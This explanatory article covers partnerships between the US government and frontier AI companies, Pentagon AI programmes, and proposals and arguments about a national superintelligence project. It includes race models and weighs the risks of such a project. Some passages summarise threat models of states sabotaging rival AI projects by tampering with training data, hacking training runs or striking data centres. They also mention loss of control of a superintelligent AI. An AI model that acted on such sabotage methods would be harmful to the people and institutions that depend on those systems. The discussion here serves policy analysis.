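# Public-private partnerships on advanced AI and the military interest in them

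## What a partnership between government and AI companies is

A public-private partnership is a standing arrangement between a government and a company that goes beyond an ordinary purchase. The two share work on a technology, its costs, access to it or control over it. Governments have long formed these partnerships for electric power and nuclear reactors. They now form them for artificial intelligence because private companies train the most capable AI models, and governments want those models for science, administration, intelligence work and war.

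The US Defense Department is one of the keenest of these government customers. (The Trump administration has called it the Department of War since September 2025, though formally changing the name requires an act of Congress.) Palantir, a private firm, supplies the department's flagship AI software, the Maven Smart System. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the armed forces use Maven for command and control, following events on a battlefield and combining intelligence from many sources, and that the military's spending on it has surged this year.

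"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, train these models. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and change how it behaves through further training. A contract that hands over the weights therefore gives the customer far more control than one that sells access through the company's servers.

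Companies limit what customers do with a model through safeguards and usage policies. Safeguards are technical measures, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or adding a filter that blocks certain answers. A usage policy is a set of contract terms that list what the customer may not use the model for. Safeguards act on each request whether or not the customer agrees with them, although someone who holds the model's weights can often remove them. A usage policy works only if the company can find out what the customer is doing and is willing to act on it, and a company may see very little of what happens on a classified military network.

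### From purchase to nationalisation

The table runs from the weakest form of state involvement to the strongest.

| Form | What the state does | Who controls what |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of a service | Pays for access to a model | The company keeps the weights and sets its terms; the state decides whether to buy and how to use the model within those terms |
| Testing agreement | Examines a model, often before release | The company decides on release; the state runs its own tests |
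| Shared research | Brings data, computers or scientists to a joint project | Each side controls what it brought, and a contract divides the results |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated site | Owns and pays for a site, and hires a firm or university to run it | The state sets the mission; the contractor manages the staff and the daily work |
| State shareholding | Owns part of the company | Managers run the company; the state has whatever votes or vetoes its shares carry |
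| Compulsion by law | Orders a company to supply, disclose or stop something | The owners keep the company; the state controls the matters its order covers |
| Nationalisation | Takes over the company | The state controls the weights, the staff and the use |

A government purchase from an AI company becomes a partnership when the company adapts its models for the customer and the two sides negotiate over permitted uses, as happened under the contracts that the Defense Department signed with four frontier AI companies in July 2025. America.gov, a federal website where people can ask questions about public services, runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. An agency could in principle buy that much the way it buys any software, without a partnership.

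Testing agreements in the United States are voluntary. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the government encourages developers to give it access to their most advanced models 30 days before public release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The main American case of shared research is the Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science programme that Trump launched in 2025. He told the Energy Department to identify supercomputers at its national laboratories that could serve the programme, and to catalogue suitable datasets within 120 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*. Most of those laboratories are owned by the government and run by contractors.

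The stronger forms have precedents outside AI. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a US president can require firms to put government orders ahead of other work. Public ownership can also begin with government construction rather than seizure. During the First World War, the US government began building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals on the Tennessee River. Henry Ford bid for them in 1921, but Congress turned him down, and the project eventually led to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public power company. In the opinion column *Why we need a TVA for AI*, the business professor Kim takes the TVA as a model for public control of computing capacity, electricity and data. He credits the column's proposals only to unnamed advocates, but two of them show why the order of the table is rough. A "golden share" carries a veto over certain decisions, so a government could block a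 dangerous release while owning almost none of the company. Non-voting shares held for the public would pay dividends but give the state no say in the company's decisions.

### What each side has that the other wants

Governments need the companies because the companies have the staff, the chips and the money.

The Defense Department set up its central AI office in late 2021, and the office has lost many senior leaders and technical staff since the start of the second Trump administration, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. Cameron Stanley, who took over the office in January 2026, previously worked at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. The cloud company Oracle delivered more than 300,000 graphics processors (the chips that train and run AI models) to its customers in one recent quarter, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft,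 Meta and Oracle*.

According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the four largest US technology spenders planned $720–740 billion of capital spending for 2026 as of their October guidance, up from a little over $640 billion in their January plans. Amazon planned $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Most of this spending goes to AI. By comparison, the Pentagon contracts of July 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million per company.

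The four firms together planned to spend in one year about 3,600 times the $200 million maximum that the Pentagon offered any one supplier. This comparison is a little unfair because it sets four companies against one contract. Google, the only one of the four that is also among those suppliers, planned to spend about 1,000 times that maximum, or $200 million roughly every nine hours. For fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI, most of it for things like unmanned aircraft and vehicles. That request is under 2 per cent of what the four firms planned to spend.

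It is fairly safe to conclude that the Defense Department could not match the companies' computing capacity with budgets of this size, and that losing a $200 million contract would barely affect a firm like Google.

The companies do not necessarily have more bargaining power, because that depends on what each side loses if they fail to agree, and contract money is only part of that loss. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the other three companies with July 2025 contracts, are not among the four big spenders, and a contract may matter more to them. With four suppliers, the Pentagon can play one off against another. Heavy spending is a burden as well as a strength. Amazon's has pushed its free cash flow below zero, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that the sums involved had frightened investors. The government also enforces competition law,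 grants permits and decides which suppliers the armed forces may use.

The ceiling is also a poor measure of what the Pentagon pays for AI-related work. In July 2026, the Pentagon gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million task order for integration work on its War Data Platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The order is four times the ceiling, and Accenture Federal Services does not train frontier models.

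The June 2026 order shows the companies' influence better than any ratio. A draft would have asked developers to submit models to the administration up to 90 days before release. Industry representatives objected that this would slow their products, Trump postponed the signing, and the final text shortened the period to 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. No contract was at stake, and the companies' influence probably came from the administration's own wish to see American models released quickly.

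Revenue is the most obvious benefit to a company of working with the state, but perhaps the least important for the largest firms. Help with security may matter more, since a rival state that stole a company's model weights would have the model itself. Trump's June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), made it US policy to protect American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries". Governments can also speed up or delay access to the land, electricity and permits that data centres need. According to HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders*, one of three orders that Trump signed in July 2025 was meant to expand data infrastructure rapidly, and another set up a programme to promote exports of American AI.

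Companies also gain political protection. When lawmakers propose restrictions, a company that helps the armed forces can argue that limiting the company would limit national defence, though whether that argument is sound depends on the restriction. Companies also benefit from the administration's general preference for voluntary commitments over binding rules. The administration has taken the same position abroad. In September 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued before the UN Security Council against new international bodies that could constrain innovation.

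### Superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

Two different things now have nearly the same name. In research and industry, superintelligence (one word) means AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field. It is still hypothetical. The case for a national project rests on the idea that whoever builds it first could gain a decisive lead over every rival.

"Super Intelligence" is the US executive branch's official term for AI of any kind. Trump introduced it on 29 September 2026 with Executive Order 14434, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), in which he told agencies to use it, or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in official communications. A week earlier, he had complained to the UN General Assembly that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". The new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition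 of AI in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, such as an email spam filter.

For now, the order changes little besides terminology. Mondaq's legal analysis *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* concludes that existing statutes, regulations and contracts remain unchanged, and that the near-term effects are mostly administrative. But Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence, possibly broader than the current definition of AI. Many federal contracts and rules use the current definition, so a new statute could change what they cover.

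The overlap can lead to misreadings. On 23 September, six days before the order, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that two progressive members of Congress had proposed banning superintelligence. They meant one type of AI, but under the executive branch's definition the same ban would also cover spam filters.

Military statements need the same care. On 13 November 2026 the Defense Department renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes Stanley as saying its mission was to "harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence" for decisive military superiority. In the official sense, the phrase refers to AI software in general, including Maven, but someone who took it in its technical sense would think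 the Pentagon had, or was about to have, a machine that outthinks everyone. The department said that existing programmes, solicitations and partnerships would continue without interruption. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reports that the Marine Corps had already told its personnel in October that rules on security, privacy, acquisition and responsible use do not change with the name.

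### Safety oversight

Safety oversight of an AI system depends on who has the right to test it, who has the right to stop it, and who is told when it fails. The rights to test and stop it must hold even when the other side objects. If a company invites government testers in but can send them away whenever it likes, they don't have a right to test.

The US testing arrangement of June 2026 is weak by that standard. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models. But the scheme is voluntary, so a developer can decline the test and release its model anyway.

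Stronger state involvement does not automatically bring better oversight, because the company and the government both need checks on their conduct, and an arrangement can provide one check without the other. As the state gains control, it becomes more able to stop a reckless company, but it also becomes harder for anyone to stop a reckless state. If a government nationalised an AI company, the same government would own, use and test the model, and the company's usage policy would be gone. Under a plain purchase, the company can refuse to serve a use it thinks dangerous, but the state has little say over how carefully the company trains its next model.

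Reporting failures to overseers is the part of oversight that gets the least attention, and it can lapse without anyone deciding that it should. After the Super Intelligence Office redesigned its website in November 2026, the leadership page listed only Stanley and his deputy. Vincent asked the Pentagon who was directing the Maven programme, and its spokespersons would not confirm a name. An anonymous source said that the officer appointed to the post had left and that several other senior posts were empty. This may only be disorder from a reorganisation. Savan Kong, a former Defense Department official, granted that reorganising is normal but said that the identity of Maven's director "isn't a minor detail". Soldiers who find a fault in the software can presumably still report it up their chain of command, but a member of Congress could not have learned from the office's website who was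 accountable for it.

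## Proposals for a national superintelligence project

The strongest forms of state involvement in AI, a merged national project or a full government takeover of the companies, are so far only proposals. Many supporters begin their case with military advantage and argue that no government would leave superintelligence to a private company for long. Some write instead about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work, which they expect shortly before superintelligence.

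### The argument from military advantage

Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. AI systems take over AI research.
2. The developer that gets there first pulls away from its rivals, and quickly.
3. Its AI yields new military capabilities in cyber operations, weapons design, the detection of hidden forces and autonomous weapons.
4. These capabilities add up to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one state override all others.
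5. The state sees this coming and takes charge of the work, or joins forces with the companies that do it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that automating AI research could greatly speed up AI development. (Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI and is now Meta's chief AI officer.) If 10,000 copies of an AI did world-class research at 100 times human speed, a decade of AI development would take a year even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold. The paper distinguishes this from existing practice, in which AI helps human researchers. Full automation was still a forecast in November 2026, when Wang warned that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves, according to Common Dreams.

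It is conjecture that the leader would then pull away. The gains from automated research might level off, and rivals might copy or steal the results. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) add that slow gains would probably not be enough even if they lasted, because other states would see where the project was heading and have time to catch up or interfere. A decisive lead requires something close to a sudden jump in capability, and nobody can show in advance that one will happen.

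The evidence for military uses of AI is strongest for cyber operations. Under the executive order of June 2026, the US government singles out AI models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, which suggests that it considers the danger real. Autonomous weapons also exist, but unmanned aircraft can fly without a frontier model. Other uses are speculative. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might expose nuclear submarines by making the ocean "transparent", find every mobile missile launcher, or run a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. They also note that the United States spent heavily on missile defence during the Cold War and never got an impermeable shield.

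To be decisive, such capabilities would mainly need to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. A state that could black out a rival's power grid but not find its missile submarines would still face nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues call this lesser advantage "subnuclear dominance" and reserve "strategic monopoly" for a lead that also defeats the deterrent. The cyber evidence supports at most a claim of subnuclear dominance.

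The claim about state involvement is better supported than the claims it is supposed to rest on, because officials need only think that AI might bring a strategic monopoly, or that a rival thinks so, to get involved. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) recounts that Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. But state involvement so far has consisted of contracts, voluntary tests and shared research, none of which puts the state in charge of building anything.

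### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He insisted that he was mainly describing what would happen, not recommending it, but he also argued that no other course was sane.

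He expected the project to come about much as the US response to Covid did. In early 2020 few officials took the virus seriously, but within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP. He thought the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, after a frightening demonstration, such as a model that helps novices make bioweapons, or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading AI companies.

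Aschenbrenner expected the Project to be closer to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than to literal nationalisation, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the cloud providers and the AI companies. The companies would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress had known nothing of the original Manhattan Project, which he considered a mistake, so key officials might need Senate confirmation. A close alliance of democracies would build superintelligence, and other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own projects. Private firms would develop the civilian uses once the danger had passed.

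His argument depends heavily on the risk of theft. If China can steal the weights of a superintelligent model, he argued, an American lead is worthless, and so is American caution, because China would decide what precautions to take with its copy. He thought that no private company could withstand a determined foreign intelligence service without the vetting, monitoring and guarded buildings that only a state can provide. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, asserting that all the frontier companies are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (infiltrated by the Chinese Communist Party). Outsiders cannot check this claim, because successful spying leaves little public trace. Even if it is true, it supports government help with security more directly than a merger. According to Lawfare, Congress chose the lighter remedy in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which directed the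 National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states.

On safety, Aschenbrenner argued that competing companies would race through the dangerous period because none could risk slowing down alone. A merged project with a clear lead could use some of it to be cautious, for instance by delaying a training run for three months when safety tests looked ambiguous. He admitted he was not confident that a government would handle such choices well. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safety features for the same scenario of direct US government control, which suggests that centralising the work does not by itself make it safe.

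Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the forecast of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed far more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner expected a merged project by 2028, so its absence in late 2026 does not refute him. But his account of the government's attitude looks only half right, because the government has become much more interested in AI but still prefers voluntary arrangements.

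*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the framing instead. It draws on securitisation theory, which holds that political actors make something a security issue by successfully presenting it as one. The essay objects that Aschenbrenner puts one nation's safety ahead of humanity's and barely considers a pause. A widely read forecast that a race is inevitable makes the race more likely, so he could not fully answer these objections by saying that he was only predicting what officials would do.

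### A Manhattan Project in name, and in money

In November 2024 the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Since the wartime project was a crash programme under military control, the comparison suggests urgency, secrecy and heavy spending. It leaves open who would own the models and what would happen to the companies.

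In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated what a national AI project's budget could buy. They wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and neither recommended nor predicted such a project. They assumed that the government would start it, pool the private sector's computing power, and spend about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project (0.4 per cent, about $122 billion today) or the Apollo programme (0.8 per cent, about $244 billion) did in its peak years.

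One estimate is based on spending $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 per cent going to hardware. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows by 30 per cent a year, and all the chips run for 100 days at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, they would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. A separate estimate, based on Nvidia's sales trend and the pooling of all the AI chips in the United States, gives about 27 million H100-type chips and 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for the largest model of mid-2025. The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought that planned gas plants could supply this if the government gave the project priority.

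They cautioned that a war over Taiwan, which might trigger a national project, would also cut off the supply of chips. They added that very large training runs need smaller trial runs first, and that money does little to shorten those.

By Fitzgerald's figures, the four largest US technology spenders plan 2026 capital spending of about three times the Apollo-sized budget. The comparison is rough, because much of the hardware they buy serves customers and never trains a frontier model. Still, it is now hard to argue that the state must step in because the companies cannot pay. Berg and Ho estimated that bringing the existing chips under one organisation would alone give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year. A government that wanted to move quickly would probably gain more by combining the companies' chips than by buying its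 own, though the companies have strong reasons to resist this.

### What Congress asked the Pentagon to do

Congress ordered a study in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, but it has not funded a Manhattan Project for AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text. The Secretary of Defense had to set up a steering committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the department's chief AI officer. Frontier AI companies have no reserved seat, although the secretary may add representatives of defence innovation centres.

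The committee must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and work out how to defend against their use of it. It must also write a policy for adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including ways for people to override them. A public report is due by 31 January 2027, possibly with a classified annex, and the committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

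Senator Mike Rounds proposed a very similar body, called the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", in July 2025 in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025). The enacted version has a vaguer title, but AGI still appears repeatedly in its list of duties. Neighbouring sections deal with more ordinary needs, including a department-wide framework for assessing AI models and a task force on isolated computing environments for experiments (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

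The provision shows that Congress considers AGI a serious enough possibility for the military to plan around, but it does not support the idea that the Defense Department should build it. The committee's job is to study, adopt and defend, and the department could do all of this while continuing to buy AI from others.

### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that superintelligence might bring a strategic monopoly, and they oppose a national project for that reason. They expect rival states to sabotage any such project before it succeeds. China, they argue, would be in danger if the United States lost control of its AI and at the mercy of the United States if it kept control, so China has good reason to stop a US project. The United States has the same reason to stop a Chinese one.

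*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state escalates in stages, starting with espionage and then covert sabotage, such as bribing an insider to tamper with training data or hacking the training process so that the finished model performs poorly. Next come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes on the building, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The paper's precedent for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities.

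*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be an easy target. Satellites would spot its desert compound, and a large share of the top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Burying the computers would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. The paper instead proposes that states deliberately leave their data centres vulnerable, build them far from cities, agree on what each step of the escalation ladder means, and open suspicious projects to inspection. Meanwhile, states would compete by making their own chips and adopting AI in their armed forces.

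MAIM deters only if a rival can tell a bid for superintelligence from normal business. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to deal with this difficulty, but they write that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence are already under way. If so, the dangerous project may run in the same data centre as an ordinary chatbot service, and a state would have to choose between attacking a large part of a rival's economy and waiting. The threat of attack may be more credible against a conspicuous government site than against commercial companies, which gives a state that wants superintelligence a reason to leave the work in private hands.

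### Whether a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue against a race to superintelligence using its supporters' premises. They grant that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. From these premises they conclude that a race would risk war, loss of control of the AI, and the end of democracy in the winning state.

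A state could race without risking war, they argue, only if its rivals had not grasped what superintelligence means, could not tell how close the project was, or thought they might win. If rivals haven't grasped it, there is no race. Hiding the project is unlikely to work, because energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would reveal it. And if rivals think they might win, the race must be close, so the leader has no spare time for safety. This last point counts directly against Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of the lead for safety work, because a lead long enough for that is also long enough to frighten the other side into attacking.

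The risk from loss of control is greater under the same premises. An AI able to defeat every army would be as dangerous to its makers as to anyone else if they lost control of it. The sudden jump in capability required for a decisive lead would also leave them little time to adapt their control methods.

None of this proves that states will hold back. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if the United States abstains. If it considers a Chinese victory as catastrophic as losing control, it will build, because building carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and abstaining carries a 20 per cent risk.

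The two authors reply that the 20 per cent is not fixed, since China's decision depends on what it expects the United States to do. They model this as a trust dilemma. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read the usual way, their printed table swaps those last two numbers, but their description makes the intended order clear.) Each state therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

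With these payoffs, restraint requires little trust. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. The threshold is low mainly because mutual restraint is worth 10. If it were worth only 3, each side would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other would hold back. If winning alone were worth more than mutual restraint, say 12 against 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best whatever the other side does.

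The main question is therefore whether a state would be better off winning the race than if nobody had raced. Supporters of a race think so, because they expect the winner to survive the race and keep control of its AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute that the race is a prisoner's dilemma for much the same reasons as Katzke and Futerman, arguing that racers overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

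Verification is the main weakness of proposals for restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt because militaries want precisely the dangerous capabilities, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could verify compliance, since a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy. That may be true of an isolated government facility, but it doesn't fit today's frontier companies well, because they train their most advanced models to sell them.

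### Who should hold the power

Even if a national project got through the race without disaster, a few people would control an extraordinary weapon. Aschenbrenner would rather the government had that control than AI companies. He argues that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the US armed forces, whereas the companies' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them. Katzke and Futerman answer that the few people in control of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country too, which would make a coup far more likely. They doubt that anyone could effectively limit power on that scale. A project built quickly and in secret would also leave little time for political oversight.

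Gibbons, a scholar of nuclear policy, raises a problem with using the nuclear chain of command as a model. In the United States the president alone can order a nuclear launch, so applying the same arrangement to superintelligence would move control from a chief executive to a president and still leave one person in charge. Most Americans are uncomfortable with this sole authority, according to polling Gibbons cites, and some members of Congress have proposed legislation to limit it. She finds the nuclear analogy useful as a warning against leaving such decisions to single individuals, whether presidents or the heads of AI companies.

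She also shows where the analogy fails. Nuclear weapons do their damage when a leader uses them, whereas an AI company releases a model to the public and the harm comes later, when some of its many users use it to attack infrastructure or make pathogens. A defender of the Project could take this as a reason to keep the most capable models inside the government, but that would not help with models that companies have already released, and it would deny everyone else the civilian benefits.

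Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects state control in every form. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalisation and shareholdings or profit-sharing deals "soft" nationalisation. He was addressing both in June 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies and press reports had described preliminary talks about federal stakes between Trump administration officials and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Thierer's main objection is that a government that part-owned the AI industry would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, whereas in a market many firms find out what works by trying different things. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

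His objection is strongest if progress in AI still depends on variety, and weaker if it depends mostly on scale, as Berg and Ho assume in their estimate. He also treats very different arrangements alike, though a government with only non-voting shares could not choose a company's approach. And taxes and general rules do little against a foreign intelligence service, the threat that most worries supporters of a national project.

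In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the US government should seize AI companies because a handful of untrustworthy owners control a weapon of mass destruction. He sees this as a question of sovereignty and proposes using the Defense Production Act. He would pay the owners nothing, whereas France paid shareholders when it nationalised industries in the 1980s. However, the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Ackerman also objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in what he calls the Security State, but seizing them under a defence statute would most likely hand their models to the same security agencies. Nationalisation would address his objection only if some other public body, with its own powers, controlled how those agencies used AI.

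### A formal model of the race

Most of these arguments assume that competition makes developers careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this idea, which can help work out what a merger might do.

Several teams (*n* in total) race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

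A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, so when *μ* is large, a team gains little by dropping precautions.

Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and the AI always works, so each has an expected value of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent, and its expected value rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. Because of this gain, the other team makes the same cut, and the same reasoning then applies from the lower level.

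It stops at *s* = 0.5, where each team can expect 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A further cut to 0.4 would bring 0.595 × 0.4 = 0.238, and a rise to 0.6 would bring 0.405 × 0.6 = 0.243, so neither team wants to move. Each still wins half the time, as at the start, but the risk of disaster has risen from zero to 50 per cent.

The same balance gives the general formula for this case. A small cut in safety, *ε*, raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds a risk of *ε*/*n* from the races that the team would have won anyway. Setting the expected gain equal to this added risk gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, so safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases.

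When teams know their own capability but not that of the others, weak teams take the most risk. When everyone knows everything, the strongest team wins, and the size of its lead decides how careful it can be: its safety level is the lead divided by *e*. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster at *μ* = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
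|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Knowing that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives a team a reason to gamble. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it lowers the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

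In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game is very different from a laboratory with billions of dollars at stake, but the result suggests that a state is more likely to take risks with safety when it believes it is losing.

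### What a merger would change

Armstrong and colleagues think the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge. They treat enmity as a separate quantity that trust or joint projects can lower. A merger of American companies under the US government might well raise enmity. Armstrong and colleagues did not draw the conclusions that follow, which are inferences from their model.

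Suppose five companies in two countries race with a moderate enmity of 0.5, and each state then merges its own companies, leaving two national projects with an enmity of 1. If no team knows any team's capability, the risk falls from 60 to 50 per cent. If each knows only its own, the risk falls from 72 to 67 per cent. If each knows every team's capability, the risk stays at about 67 per cent. With three companies at the start, the same merger raises the risk from 33 to 50 per cent without information, from 63 to 67 per cent with private information, and from 53 to 67 per cent with full information. Without information, risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so a merger lowers it only if the number of teams falls by a larger factor than enmity rises.

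Enmity is likely to rise for two reasons. First, OpenAI and Google are rivals, but neither would see the other's success as a national catastrophe. Merging them would remove this mild rivalry and leave the fierce one between states, so average enmity would rise even if nobody's feelings changed. Second, a national project that declared supremacy as its aim would harden feelings abroad. The model only covers enmity up to *e* = 1, which leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials could come close to that view, and recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

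The best argument for a merger is that a project that pooled the best staff and most of the chips should be stronger than any one company. The model omits this advantage because it draws every team's capability from the same range. With full information and *e* = 1, a lead of 0.2 supports a safety level of 0.2, and a lead of 0.6 supports 0.6. This is Aschenbrenner's argument for using a lead to make AI safer. It holds as long as nobody steals the AI or attacks the data centre, and the model includes neither risk.

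In the model, secrecy generally lowers the risk because rivals don't know each other's strength. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that outside the model it also makes agreement harder, because no state will trust a promise it cannot check. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing tends to produce secrecy, which makes public debate about the dangers harder.

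Merging American developers would not reduce the number of serious teams in other countries either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns, though few of the programmes could compete with a frontier company. A joint project that included the rival state would lower both the number of teams and the hostility between them. Hendrycks and colleagues mention such a scheme, an international consortium modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and report that policymakers have shown less interest in it than in a Manhattan Project.

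## Nuclear weapons and naval reactors as precedents

The Manhattan Project, whose name people borrow when they call for a national AI project, was a partnership with private organisations. When it began in 1942, the US government did not employ the physicists who understood how a bomb might work or the engineers who could build factories for it, so the Army Corps of Engineers, which managed the project, hired universities and companies to do most of the work. The US Navy has relied similarly on contractors for its nuclear submarines, with a far better safety record. Both programmes had public money, military secrecy and capable firms, so none of those can explain the difference in safety.

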